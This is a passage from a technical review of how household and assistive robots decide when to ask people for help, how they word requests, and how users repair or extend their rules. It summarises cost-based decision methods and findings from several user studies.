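The AmbiK paper tested KnowNo, two other conformal methods and two simple baselines on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models. It used 100 AmbiK examples for calibration and 800 others for testing. The robot usually either never asked for help or always asked. In preference tasks that depended on a choice of object, every method's prediction sets overlapped with the correct sets by less than 20%. In most cases, a baseline in which the model labelled its best option "certain" or "uncertain" covered what the user wanted better than the conformal methods did.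 It is unclear how often the methods could tell the ambiguous version of a task from the unambiguous one, because the paper's table shows a larger set for the ambiguous version in up to 44% of pairs, but its text reports much lower figures.

Ivanova and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. The models, especially the GPT ones, gave their first choice a much higher probability than any other, so often only one option remained. KnowNo's original test was easier, with 300 simple tasks and only three or four objects in each scene. When Ivanova's team repeated it with GPT-3.5, KnowNo chose correctly 79% of the time. It asked for help in 80% of cases, though by their count only 170 of the 300 tasks were ambiguous.

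All these models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. AmbiK's scoring is also debatable, because it counts a question as correct only when it concerns a preference, although Ivanova and colleagues consider obvious questions more acceptable when safety is involved. Under the cost formula, a robot should be much quicker to ask about a plate that might shatter in the microwave than about which mug to use.

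### Ambiguous or impossible

A robot can resolve an ambiguous instruction by asking a question. But if someone requests a slice of tomato when the only tomato is whole and the robot cannot cut, asking "Which slice do you mean?" would only confuse them. A method that only decides between acting and asking does not distinguish ambiguous instructions from ones the robot cannot carry out.

Derner's CATWAY separates them. It decides whether a robot that plans with a language model should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (because the robot lacks an object, a place or an ability) or unsafe. Derner gave each combination a cost:

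| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot multiplies each penalty by the probability of that condition, adds up each row and picks the action with the lowest total. Suppose it judges "Add a tomato slice" 80% likely to be clear and 20% likely to be infeasible. The total is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for executing, 1 for asking and 3.2 for refusing, so the robot executes the instruction. If a toddler may be reaching for the tray, 5 percentage points move from clear to unsafe. The totals become 1.6 for executing, 1.05 for asking and 3 for refusing, so the robot asks. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it only when more than 18/19, or about 95%, sure that it is clear. If the only doubt is between clear and ambiguous, the threshold is 5/6,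 or about 83%.

To get the probabilities, Derner had a language model classify each instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A statistical model turned these answers into four probabilities. Derner fitted the statistical model on 432 household instructions and left it unchanged for all the tests. The tests used other household instructions, new ones for a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot, and TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home instructions by other researchers. Some of the household instructions came from AmbiK, but Derner left out choices between interchangeable tableware because a sensible assistant would pick one without asking. That would probably rule out the question about the mugs.

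Six setups, made up of three small language models each with and without a reasoning step, gave these average costs per instruction:

| Method | Calls to the language model | Household | Factory and delivery | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal set, similar to KnowNo | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that lists the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
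| Prompt that asks for a decision | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any setup, even when a scripted user insisted. But it was also more cautious with harmless instructions, executing 72% of the clear household ones, compared with 92% for the prompt that only asks for a decision. Outside the household tests, the conformal set did about as well as CATWAY, and the differences were not statistically significant. A method that loses its guarantee in a new setting may therefore still perform well there, but nobody can promise this in advance. The factory and delivery instructions were easier for the models than the household ones.

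Calibration from one setting can make a robot ask too much in another. Derner showed this with a version of CATWAY that uses only the ten votes. The models often voted unanimously, so the method adds a small number *v* to the count for each condition, which leaves some probability for conditions with no votes. After ten votes for "clear", the counts are 10 + *v* for clear and *v* for each of the others. With the costs above, executing is cheapest only if the probability of clear exceeds 5 times that of ambiguous, plus 2 times infeasible, plus 18 times unsafe. This gives

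10 + *v* > 25 × *v*, or *v* < 5/12 ≈ 0.417

For Gemma 4 without reasoning, the household data gave a *v* of 0.447, just over the limit, so the robot asked about every instruction judged clear in all ten votes. In the household tests, 38 of 199 of these unanimous votes were wrong, and asking did little harm. In the factory and delivery tests, all 42 were right, so every question was unnecessary. The three ratings in the full version of CATWAY largely prevent this.

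Derner's tests used only text, with no moving robot and with scripted user replies. One researcher set the costs by judgement. The costs for infeasible instructions also rest on the assumption that a question can only clarify what the user wants. If someone nearby can slice the tomato, asking them to do it may be much better than refusing, but a designer would need to add that request as a separate action with its own cost.

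### What to ask about: a feeding robot

Real people answered the robot's questions in three studies reported in *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* (Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues, 2026). The robot arm uses a fork to pick up food for people who cannot easily feed themselves. Four separate modules name a food on the plate, find it in the camera image, choose a skill (skewering, scooping or twirling) and work out where to place the fork. If any module fails, the robot may miss the bite, so it has to decide what to ask about as well as when to ask.

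For each module, the robot has a confidence *c* and an estimate *q* of the effort its question would demand. With a fully reliable user, it keeps asking as long as

1 − *c* ≥ λ × *q*

This is the earlier comparison in another form. The chance of a mistake is 1 − *c*, and designers set λ higher to spare users more effort. The robot chooses the module by looking for the combination of questions and unaided steps with the lowest total of effort and uncertainty. It also stores users' corrections about foods and skills and reuses them when it sees a similar image, so it doesn't have to repeat a question.

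The first study had 10 participants without disabilities, who wore resistance bands to imitate limited mobility. The robot tried to pick up five pieces of food with each method, making up to three attempts per piece. Participants reported significantly less mental and physical demand with the robot that asked selectively than with one that asked about every module. They also rated the selective robot as more successful than one that never asked, and gave it the highest satisfaction ratings.

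In the second study, with 10 other participants, Banerjee and colleagues made the food detector give a random wrong label 90% of the time. They compared their method with one that always asks about the module with the lowest confidence, however much effort the answer takes. Their method led to significantly better performance, lower workload and higher satisfaction. Considering effort when choosing the question therefore helped, although the researchers had designed the fault.

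The third study took place at home with two people who need help with eating, a woman with multiple sclerosis and a man with a spinal cord injury. Both preferred the selective robot to one that always or never asked. One said that a few more questions took little extra effort because they already use a tablet every day, but still rated constant asking as more work. This participant would also have liked voice control. The other found it frustrating to wait while the robot tried and failed. A robot that asks fewer questions to spare its user effort can therefore take up more of the user's time.

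Two people are too few to show how users with disabilities in general would respond, and the lab participants were all aged 33 or under. The sessions were also short, and questions that don't bother users at one meal may become tiresome after a month. A more basic limit for missing rules is that users can only choose among outputs the modules already have. If a piece of chicken is too big to eat and the robot has no cutting skill, asking the user questions will not enable it to make the piece smaller.

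### Which actions deserve a question

The cost formula implies that robots should consult people mainly about risky actions. *If It's Safe, Don't Ask* (Leusmann, Schömbs and colleagues, 2026) makes this its central recommendation. It links involving users in risky behaviours to lower frustration, and advises against asking about safe ones.

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) reports a similar result for household tasks. Participants ranked robots that differed in who controlled them. Among those who stressed that a task was low-risk, over 90% gave first place to a fully autonomous robot or one they had programmed themselves. For playing a board game with their mother or feeding the dog, participants most often preferred to control the robot themselves, and the fully autonomous robot ranked last. Participants also wanted to be more involved when a robot helped them than when a person did.

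A board game carries little risk of injury, and participants gave social and emotional reasons for wanting a human in control. A designer who sets *W* from the chance of injury alone would therefore leave out some of the actions that people most want to control. But the rankings concern who controls the robot, and people who want control of a task might still dislike a robot that keeps interrupting them with questions.

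No rule for when to ask for help works if the robot is confident but wrong. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026), the user starts the exchange instead, by pressing a button when something goes wrong. This worked for failures that the robot could not detect itself. People interacted with the robot more often but felt less anxious, which suggests that the number of interactions is a poor measure of annoyance when users choose when to interact. However, some participants did not press the button even when the robot failed. They were also watching it closely at an event, and a user in another room would miss more failures.

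### Wording the request

A robot also has to tell its helper what to do. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem, and *Recovering from Failure by Asking for Help* (Knepper, Tellex and colleagues, 2015) continues the work. In inverse semantics, the robot starts from the help it needs and looks for words that a listener is likely to understand correctly, whereas software that understands speech starts from a person's words and finds the objects they refer to.

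Suppose there is one whole tomato in the tray and another in a bowl. A helper who hears "Please slice the tomato" has a 50% chance of picking the right one. If the request is "Please slice the tomato in the tray", the chance might be 95%. These probabilities are the values of *h* in the cost formula. For the guest's lunch, the more specific request raises the benefit of asking from 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the cost of the question, to 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

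In CATWAY's tests, the robot always asked, "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?" This question suits an ambiguous instruction, but if the problem is that the tomato hasn't been sliced, the owner would probably just repeat that they want a slice on the bread. The owner could act on a request that states the obstacle and the action needed, such as "The tomato in the tray is whole and I can't cut it. Please slice it and put the slices back in the tray."

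Some of the feeding robot's questions require the user to know more than others. Anyone can answer "Could you tell me a food item that is on the plate?" But to answer "For the food item on the plate, what skill should I use?", the user has to know which skills the robot has. "Should I skewer it, scoop it or twirl it?" would be easier for a newcomer.

How a robot asks may also matter. Boos and colleagues (2022) reported that polite, unambiguous requests made people more willing to help an autonomous delivery robot. Politeness and clarity probably matter more in the street than at home, because a passer-by gains nothing from the delivery and can walk on.

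## User studies: people teaching and repairing the robot's rules

If someone agrees to slice the tomato, the robot can finish one sandwich, but it will need the same help next time. An owner who wants the robot to manage without help has to change its policy by adding a rule, demonstrating a movement, teaching it a word or adjusting a setting. Researchers have tested all four methods, mostly in short sessions with tasks the researchers chose.

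### Scripts, trigger-action rules and goals

The form of a program affects which gaps people leave in it. *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, from the University of Chicago, compared four forms in a study of 409 people recruited online. Participants learned one form in a tutorial, then dragged blocks together on a screen to program a simulated household robot. The ten tasks included driving to the kitchen and avoiding a person who wanders from room to room.

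- *Script.* The user puts the steps in order and can add conditions and loops.
- *Trigger-action rules.* Each rule names an event and an action, and may add a condition.
- *Goals only.* The user describes the desired outcome, and the robot learns by trial and error how to reach it.
- *Goals with lists.* The user also lists every action the robot may need and every fact it should check.

In one task, either coffee or mail appears on the porch. The robot has to take coffee to the bedroom and mail to the kitchen. Several participants wrote a program that moved only one of the two. A single test can easily fail to reveal the missing rule, because the program works whenever the item it handles appears.

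The researchers classified the errors in the incorrect programs, which came from 147 of the participants:

| Form | Overlooked a possible situation | Other common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 48.1% | Missing loop (37.0%), loop with the wrong condition (29.6%) |
| Trigger-action rules | 45.0% | Conflicting rules (32.5%), missing rule (30.0%) |
| Goals only | 46.0% | A goal for every step instead of the outcome (34.0%), no priorities (30.0%) |
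| Goals with lists | 24.5% | Incomplete lists (49.0%), a goal for every step (37.7%) |

These percentages are shares of the incorrect programs, and one program could contain several errors. Thirteen people overlooked a situation when they wrote goals with lists, the same number as with scripts. The percentage for goals with lists is lower, at 24.5%, because the lists led to many more incorrect programs.

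People who stated goals still overlooked situations. Neither goal form did significantly better than scripts or trigger-action rules on any of the ten tasks, and on some it did worse. When the task was to clear three pieces of mail off the porch, both goal forms had significantly lower success rates than scripts and trigger-action rules. Part of the difficulty is that the robot can only recognise a goal by what it senses around it, so users have to express "no mail on the porch" as something like "I am on the porch and there is no mail here", which few people would think of saying.

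The participants were more like ordinary users than roboticists would be. But they had no robot at home and did not have to use the programs they wrote day to day.

### Rules that get in each other's way

Nearly a third of the incorrect trigger-action programs contained rules that called for different actions in response to the same event. A repair can easily cause this problem. Suppose the owner of the sandwich robot adds a rule: "If a whole tomato is in the tray, ask someone to slice it." The next day the tray holds three slices and a whole tomato, so the new rule applies along with the old rule for using a slice. If new rules take priority, the robot asks for help with a sandwich it could have made alone before the repair. The owner meant the new rule to apply only when there were no slices, but did not say so.

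Software can find many such conflicts before the robot moves by comparing each pair of rules and reporting any situation in which both apply but require different actions. The owner then has to choose between them, which is much easier than spotting the conflict. Some programming tools already check whether the result of one action satisfies the precondition of the next.

Finding a missing rule automatically is harder, because the software needs a list of situations to test. In a simulated house where a toy can be in any of four rooms and the robot can start in any of four, there are only 16 starting positions, and a computer can run the program from each one. In a real kitchen, nobody can list every condition that could make an action fail (the qualification problem), so an automatic check can show that the rules agree with each other but not that they cover every situation.

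### Polaris: stating goals and checking the plan

*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) presents Polaris, a tablet tool with a planner that fills in steps the user leaves out. The user draws a series of checkpoints and specifies what should be true at each, and the planner works out the actions that lead from one to the next.

In their example, a caregiver wants a robot to bring a resident lunch. The single checkpoint "lunch delivered" might be enough, except that this resident is usually in the recreation area at midday and the facility requires residents to eat in their rooms. The caregiver therefore adds an earlier checkpoint in which the robot alerts the resident. The planner has no information about the rule, so the caregiver has to account for it, but the caregiver does not need to know how the robot picks up a tray.

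Before the robot starts, a screen called the Plan Visualizer shows each planned action on a map. Porfirio and colleagues tested whether it helped. Their 32 participants were professionals and students who volunteered from the US Naval Research Laboratory, rather than the caregivers in the example. Participants had ten minutes to program a real robot to help clear up after a dinner party. The robot had to bring a dirty plate and cup to the participant for washing, then put them in a cupboard. Seventeen participants had the visualizer and 15 did not.

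Only 14 of the 32 participants wrote a program that could achieve at least three of the four objectives, which were to get each dish clean and to get each one into the cupboard. Eight of the 14 had the visualizer. Two other programs could not produce a plan. Plans made with the visualizer left people significantly less work. Results on most other measures were also better with it, but not significantly.

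How people used the visualizer seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Eight participants used it to check or correct their work, and their programs could achieve 3.6 of the four objectives on average. Four ignored it and averaged 0.75. Two relied on it heavily but could not fix the errors it revealed, and averaged 0.5. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, so those who used the visualizer well may have been better at the task anyway. Participants who were more familiar with robots also tended to write better programs, so the results may not hold for caregivers.

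In this task, the robot has to wait until a clean dish is on the drying rack before putting it away. Omitting this condition works much like a missing rule. The robot looks for the dish on the counter, does not find it and cannot continue. Participants in the study had a few seconds to put the dish back on the counter before the robot halted. Putting it back let the robot continue, but the condition was still missing from the program.

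### The gap moves into the planner's model

If the sandwich robot's owner used Polaris, the whole program might be one checkpoint, "the tomato is on the bread". The result would then depend on the planner's model of the available actions, which an expert wrote in advance.

- *The model is complete.* The planner adds the slicing step, and the owner never has to think about it.
- *Place lacks the precondition.* The visualizer shows the tomato going straight from the tray to the bread. An attentive owner may notice and add an earlier checkpoint, "the tomato is sliced".
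- *The model has no term for "sliced".* The owner has no way to express the missing checkpoint. The visualizer shows a tomato on the bread, which looks correct.
- *There is no Slice action.* The owner can ask for a sliced tomato, but the planner has no way to produce one.

The first case is an advantage over scripts, because one expert entry fixes the problem in every program that uses the model. In the last two, the owner cannot fix the problem within Polaris, and someone has to change the model. Planners such as LASP can add a missing precondition after an error, but they also need an action that makes the precondition true.

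The model in Polaris also cannot represent uncertainty about where a person is or how many items of one kind there are, and programs cannot contain loops. If a checkpoint contains contradictory goals, such as a one-armed robot holding two things, Polaris leaves that checkpoint and every one after it out of the plan. Porfirio and colleagues suggest that future versions should detect and fix contradictions automatically. In interviews, some participants said they found it hard to think in goals instead of actions, which fits the Chicago results.

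### Demonstrating a new branch

An owner who cannot describe the missing step may still be able to show it. In *See and Switch* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), the user extends a recorded task when the robot meets a situation the recording does not fit. In one task, the robot measures a voltage by touching a probe to a contact point. The recorded movement works until someone closes a small door over the contact.

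The system is designed to handle this as follows:

1. The robot replays the recording and compares the view from a camera near its gripper with images from earlier runs.
2. If the view looks unfamiliar, it alerts the user.
3. If nothing is wrong, the user approves with a button or a thumbs-up. The robot continues and keeps the new images as further examples of a normal run.
4. If something is wrong, the user demonstrates the rest of the task from that point, starting in this case with opening the door.
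5. The system splits the original recording there and stores the demonstration as a second branch. On later runs, it chooses the branch whose images best match what the camera sees.

Vanc and colleagues tested this with eight people aged 24 to 40, seven of them novices. The participants taught a real robot arm to take the voltage measurement, to pick up a peg from either of two places and to wrap a cable. They taught each task by moving the arm by hand, by using a joystick and by making hand gestures. They gave 168 demonstrations, which the robot replayed about 900 times in all.

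The participants flagged unfamiliar situations themselves, so that late or missed alarms from an automatic detector would not distort the other results. The researchers tested automatic detection afterwards on the recorded images, and the best version of the detector was more than 90% accurate at 47 of the 79 points where the task could branch. The study is therefore good evidence that novices can add a branch, but weaker evidence that the robot would have detected when it needed one.

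Choosing between known branches worked better. With one example run per branch, the system chose correctly 80.7% of the time, and with two more examples of each, 90.6%. For demonstrations given by guiding the arm, Vanc and colleagues combined the accuracy of these choices with the success rate of the movements:

| Task | Success when a person chose the branch | Estimated success when the system chooses |
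|---|---|---|
| Pick up the peg | 92.9% | 81.4% |
| Measure the voltage | 93.3% | 76.2% |
| Wrap the cable | 70.3% | 62.4% |

Each added choice lowers the success rate, even if the choice is fairly accurate. If a movement works 93% of the time, the success rate drops to about 84% after one choice with 90% accuracy, and to about 75% after two.

The camera view also limits what a new branch can fix. If the door is outside the picture, the image is the same whether the door is open or closed, so another demonstration will not remove this blind spot.

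### Keeping the old branches intact

In See & Switch, adding a branch leaves the old recordings unchanged, and the system considers only the branches available at the current point in the task. Teaching the robot to handle a closed door therefore cannot worsen how it picks up the probe. Systems that retrain a neural network policy, such as Recova, risk damaging old behaviour because the same parameters produce both the old behaviour and the new.

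The protection is incomplete because the robot can still choose a new branch when an old one was right, and more branches create more chances for a mistake. In a separate test with up to eight arrangements of the task board, the best version stayed above 90% accuracy with up to five alternatives.

The branches also cannot rejoin. Suppose the sandwich robot has a recording that works when the tomato is sliced, the cheese is sliced and the bread bag is open. Any of these three conditions may fail, and each failure needs its own short detour. If the robot could return to the original recording after a detour, the owner would need three extra demonstrations. Without rejoining, each detour has to continue to the end of the task and include its own versions of the later detours. The three conditions can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so the owner needs seven extra demonstrations. A fourth condition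 would raise this to 15. Vanc and colleagues list the lack of rejoining as a limitation, and it could soon become the main one in a real kitchen.

A demonstration takes little time. For the peg task, guiding the arm by hand took 17 seconds on average, compared with 26 with the joystick and 38 with gestures. Wrapping the cable took 24 seconds with hand guidance and over a minute with either the joystick or gestures. All eight participants still preferred the remote methods. They all tried the three methods in the same order, starting with hand guidance, so practice may have influenced their preference. Even so, it suggests that designers should not choose a teaching method on speed alone.

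### Teaching the robot a word

Sometimes the robot has the right movement but cannot tell which object the user means. *SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that handles this by learning unfamiliar words through conversation. In the main example, a person asks it to put the two Granny Smith apples in a basket. The robot can find the apples but cannot distinguish a Granny Smith from a Golden Delicious. It can ask the person to point, or start and let the person correct it.

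The robot also draws logical conclusions from the person's responses. If it asks for "a granny smith" and the person points to an apple, it learns about that apple only. If it asks for "the two granny smiths" and the person points to two, it can also conclude that none of the others are Granny Smiths. Similarly, if the robot should pick up a cube but picks up the wrong object, and the person corrects it by saying "No. This is a sphere", it learns that the object is a sphere and not a cube.

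Each question has a cost, which represents the person's effort. In the test with a real robot, each object the person had to point to cost 0.2, and each descriptive term in the question cost 0.6. "Granny smith" counts as one term, so the two questions cost:

- "Show me a granny smith": 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8
- "Show me the two granny smiths": 2 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0

Success earned 1 point, so asking the second question cancelled out the whole reward for the task. It was still the better choice. A version of the robot that ignored logical consequences always asked the question with the smaller penalty, then picked up wrong fruit and needed several corrections. Over three arrangements of fruit, the full system averaged a total of 0.50 points, compared with −2.03 for this version and −3.17 for a robot that learned only from corrections. By the third arrangement, the full system no longer needed to ask.

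The evidence that the full system understood the word better is mixed. In 60 simulated tasks with blocks, it recognised the relevant objects about 10% better than the corrections-only version. With the real fruit, the full system had the highest recognition score according to the paper's text, but the table lists 41.7 for both versions. The clearer benefit in that test was that the robot needed fewer corrections.

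No end users took part in a study. In the simulation, the teacher was a program that always answered correctly, and in the small fruit test, a human teacher helped. Ordinary people are less precise. Someone with four Granny Smiths might point to only two because two are enough, and the robot would wrongly conclude that the others are a different kind of apple. For the sandwich robot, a similar conversation could replace the label "tomato" with "sliced tomato" and "whole tomato", if the robot can tell them apart on camera. The robot would then stop putting a whole tomato on the bread, but it would still need a way to get slices.

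### Finding out what confused the robot

People often cannot tell what needs fixing in a trained policy. In a pilot study reported in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), five people tried to identify which features of a simulated scene a robot arm's policy depended on, and none did better than chance.

The method that Peng and colleagues propose shows the user a counterfactual demonstration, which is what the robot would have done if one thing in the scene had been different. Suppose a robot that trained with ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner might blame the coffee table or the position of the mug. The method works like this:

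1. The owner demonstrates the task once in the scene where the robot failed.
2. The system edits the image of the scene, for example by turning the glass mug into a ceramic one, and checks what the policy would do.
3. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy's movements match the demonstration, and shows the owner the result.
4. The owner says whether that feature should matter.
5. If it should not, the system makes copies of the demonstration in which the mug has other materials, and trains the policy on them.

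One demonstration can therefore replace many. In the most complex of the three simulated settings, objects could have any of 81 colours. If the owner says that colour does not matter, the system can produce a version of the demonstration for each colour without asking for more demonstrations.

Twenty people took part in the main study in person at MIT, and only 10% had worked with machine learning. In all three settings, they identified the cause of the robot's failure significantly more accurately with counterfactuals than without. Policies trained on the more accurate answers also needed fewer demonstrations.

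Two details of the study weaken this result. A program supplied the demonstrations, so the study did not test whether participants could have given good ones. It is also unclear who was compared, because the paper describes separate groups of participants but also says that people judged each failure first without a counterfactual and then with one. If the same people did both, some of the improvement may have come from judging the same failure twice.

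The method works for the glass mug because the old movement is still right and the policy only needs to learn that the material is irrelevant. It would not work for a whole tomato if the policy had never learned to cut. The owner's demonstration would include cutting, and step 3 would fail because no edit to the picture would make the policy produce that movement. The system also needs a list of features that might matter and software that can edit each one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that both may be hard to get in a cluttered home.

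### One person's fix and another's preference

The fourth step matters because people can want different things from the same instruction. If a robot trained with apples is asked for fruit and fails to fetch an orange, one user may want it to learn that any fruit will do, while another may have meant only apples, so a designer who assumed either answer would be wrong for some users.

Peng and colleagues tested this by giving participants goals in which a feature either mattered or did not. When it mattered, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, they could have taught the robot to ignore something important to the task. The researchers chose these goals, and people might be more careful about their own preferences, or less sure what those are.

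Asking the user works well if the robot has only one user. In a shared home, the robot may also need to remember who gave each answer, because an instruction like "Leave the tomato out" may suit the person who gave it and annoy the rest of the household. None of these studies had several people repairing the same robot, so they offer little evidence on how to settle disagreements between users.

### Repair from button taps

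All the repairs so far require the user to stop and teach. In *Iterative Repair of Social Robot Programs from Implicit User Feedback*, Chung and Cakmak instead use the buttons people press to get past a problem. Their robot asks questions or leads neck exercises, and it has to judge when the person has finished. A programmer writes the rules but leaves some numbers unset, such as how loud a sound has to be to count as speech. If the robot moves on too early, the user taps "Go back". If it waits too long, the user taps "Next". After each session, the software works out which settings would have made those taps unnecessary.

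It does this by giving each possible setting a probability, then multiplying it by how closely the robot's behaviour under that setting would have matched the corrected session. In an invented example, the robot may wait for one second of silence or for three, and both settings start at 50%. It uses the one-second setting and interrupts a thoughtful speaker, who taps "Go back". The three-second setting would have matched the corrected session 90% of the time and the one-second setting 60%. The probability of three seconds rises to

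0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

If the speaker does not bother to tap, the software treats the interruption as correct. The one-second setting now gets a match of 100%. If the three-second setting gets 60%, its probability falls to

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 38%

The same interruption has then made the robot more likely to interrupt again.

Ten people from the University of Washington, with an average age of 23, tried each of the two activities four times on a real tabletop robot. At first, the robot responded only to the buttons.

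| Average for each activity | First session | Fourth session |
|---|---|---|
| Taps needed, neck exercises | 6 | 0.25 |
| Taps needed, questions | 5 | 2.88 |
| Fluency rating out of 5, neck exercises | 2.00 | 4.13 |
| Fluency rating out of 5, questions | 2.20 | 3.83 |

A drop in taps alone would be weak evidence that the robot improved, since people who give up on correcting it also tap less. The ratings make improvement more likely. But the robot started with settings that made it ignore everything people said and did, so it had plenty of room to improve, and no group used a robot whose settings stayed the same.

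Three participants thought their robot had not improved. One said it had become very fast at skipping questions "while I'm still talking". Chung and Cakmak found that some participants had not tapped "Go back" when the robot moved on too soon, and that others had often moved out of the camera's view. Both behaviors led the software to choose settings that did not help or made things worse. A robot that learns from corrections therefore needs a way to tell whether a user who doesn't correct it approves or is indifferent, and an easy way to undo a bad repair.

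This method can adjust an existing rule but cannot add a new one. It could correct the weight at which a scale under the tray classifies a tomato as whole, but only if a programmer had already written a rule that used the scale.

A good setting may also stop working when conditions change. One participant from the main study did the question activity three times in a quiet room and then three times in a noisy indoor area. The taps needed fell from 5 to 0 in the quiet room, returned to 5 after the move, and then fell to 3 and 2. Adapting took longer the second time, partly because of the noise and partly because the software first had to unlearn what it had learned in the quiet room. With only one participant, this is more an illustration than a measurement. The same thing could happen in a home where a slow speaker and a fast one take turns with the robot, each unknowingly undoing the other's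 repair.

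## Surveys and observed reactions: what people expect when a robot is stuck

Teaching a robot takes time, and someone who has just come home with the shopping may want the robot to find another way to do the job. It is less certain that they would accept its solution. Researchers have asked people what a stuck robot should do and have watched how people react when a robot fails in front of them. What people say they want does not always match how they behave.

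### Requests the robot cannot carry out as asked

Lee and colleagues recruited 162 people online and gave each one of six short vignettes about a household robot. In one, the user asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone is painting the counter and another member of the household has told the robot not to use it. The robot puts the groceries on the kitchen table instead. The researchers call this a repair, although it changes only what the robot does this time, not its rules.

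Participants saw four versions of their story in random order. After each one, they filled in questionnaires on trust and satisfaction and said whether the robot had acted appropriately and whether its explanation had helped.

| What the robot did | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Repair, naming the type of problem | 47.5% | 58.0% |
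| Repair, with the reason for the problem | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Repair, with the reasons for the problem and for the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust and satisfaction were significantly higher with any of the repairs than when the robot did nothing, and higher still when it gave reasons. The last three rows differ only in the explanation, yet approval of the action itself rises by 29 percentage points. Naming the type of problem was often not enough. For example, one participant who was told that the request conflicted with existing rules wanted to know which rules.

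The study did not test a robot that stopped and explained why, or one that made a repair without saying anything, so it cannot separate the benefit of the repair from the benefit of the explanation. This matters for a robot that cannot slice a tomato, since stopping may be its only option. One participant said that inaction made the user feel "disregarded", and a robot that says "The tomato is whole and I can't cut it" might prevent much of that feeling.

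People's views of the repairs also depended heavily on the story:

| Request | Obstacle | What the robot did instead | Judged inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the groceries on the counter | Another user has ruled out the counter | Put them on the table | 11% |
| Bring a drink | The user did not say which | Chose one using the user's habits and preferences | 18% |
| Clean the kitchen table | Another user needs the table | Cleaned the counter, as the user usually does before dinner | 37% |
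| Fill a vase with flowers from the backyard | The robot cannot get outside | Took flowers from another vase | 52% |
| Walk the dogs | The robot is not physically able to | Opened the back door to let them out | 65% |

In the sixth story, which combined another user's request with a physical limit, 23% objected.

Lee and colleagues traced the objections to three risks. Opening the door was a safety risk, because the dogs could run away and strangers could get in. Cleaning the counter raised privacy concerns, because the robot had learned the user's routine without the user realising. Moving the flowers added complexity, or extra work, because the user now had another vase to fill. Privacy does not fully explain the objection to cleaning the counter, because the robot also relied on habits when it chose a drink, and few people minded. Perhaps they minded less because the user had asked for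 a drink but not for a clean counter. Only one story represented each risk, so other differences between the stories may also have affected the answers.

### When people would rather the robot stopped

For a second study, Lee and colleagues invited 24 people to meet a robot in person and assigned eight to each risk. Participants gave the robot a task while they were busy with something else, then saw pictures of what it had done and asked it why. The robot, a commercial model called Temi, gave scripted answers. The researchers then interviewed participants about what the robot should have done.

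| Risk | Considered it severe | What participants commonly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 of 8 | Stop, describe the danger and wait for instructions (5 of 8 opposed automatic repair) |
| Complexity | 5 of 8 | Go ahead only if the consequences are minor (6 of 8) |
| Privacy | 4 of 8 | Act alone within limits the user has set (4 of 8) |

In the complexity stories, participants were happy with a robot that put some toys in the wrong place, because it had tidied most of the room. They were unhappy with one that tried to open a door and spilled the groceries. They said it should have stopped at the door and called for help. For minor problems, a brief explanation was enough, with more detail on request.

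In the privacy stories, the robot read text messages and listened to conversations to work out what a vague request meant. Most participants still put usefulness first, provided they knew what the robot was doing and kept control. Three participants pointed out that everyone in a household might need to agree on the limits.

By these preferences, a sandwich robot could probably use cucumber instead of tomato and explain the change, but should ask before picking up a knife near a child. This fits the earlier finding that people mainly want robots to consult them about risky actions. However, the robot has to recognise the risk first. If a robot that opens the back door for the dogs has no rule about open doors, an instruction to stop when something is dangerous would not help. The findings also come from interviews with a few people about hypothetical events, so they are more useful for design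 ideas than for measuring how common each preference is.

### What people want to hear

Batra and colleagues asked people about recovery right after they had used a failing robot. The robot was a crash cart, a chest of drawers for emergency medical supplies, fitted with lights and a voice. The participant asked for an item, and the cart named the right drawer and lit it up. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher secretly controlled the cart and made it fail in four ways. It told the participant to open "the drawer" without saying which, answered three seconds late, pointed to the wrong drawer, or said it had not understood.

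Twelve of the 41 participants were healthcare workers, who used a cart of medical supplies in a hospital, though not during real emergencies. The other 29 looked for items such as batteries and pencils in a laboratory.

In the 153 failed attempts analysed, the most common main emotions were confusion (31%), annoyance (26%) and frustration (20%). Participants also felt less in control after failures. After successful attempts, they mostly felt surprise and relief. Over about five attempts, confusion became less common and frustration more common. An explanation can clear up confusion, but it may help less when someone already understands the problem and is frustrated by it.

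When participants chose how the robot should have recovered, they most often wanted it to ask them to repeat or clarify the request (74 mentions), admit and correct its mistake (59) or name the right drawer (45). Batra and colleagues report that 63.9% of users preferred verbal recovery, but this figure is the share of all mentions, and participants could choose several strategies. They also write that the survey listed only verbal options for roughly the first half of the samples, which would inflate the figure, although elsewhere they write that every failed attempt came with both kinds of question. People plausibly want the robot to say something, but the size of the preference is uncertain.

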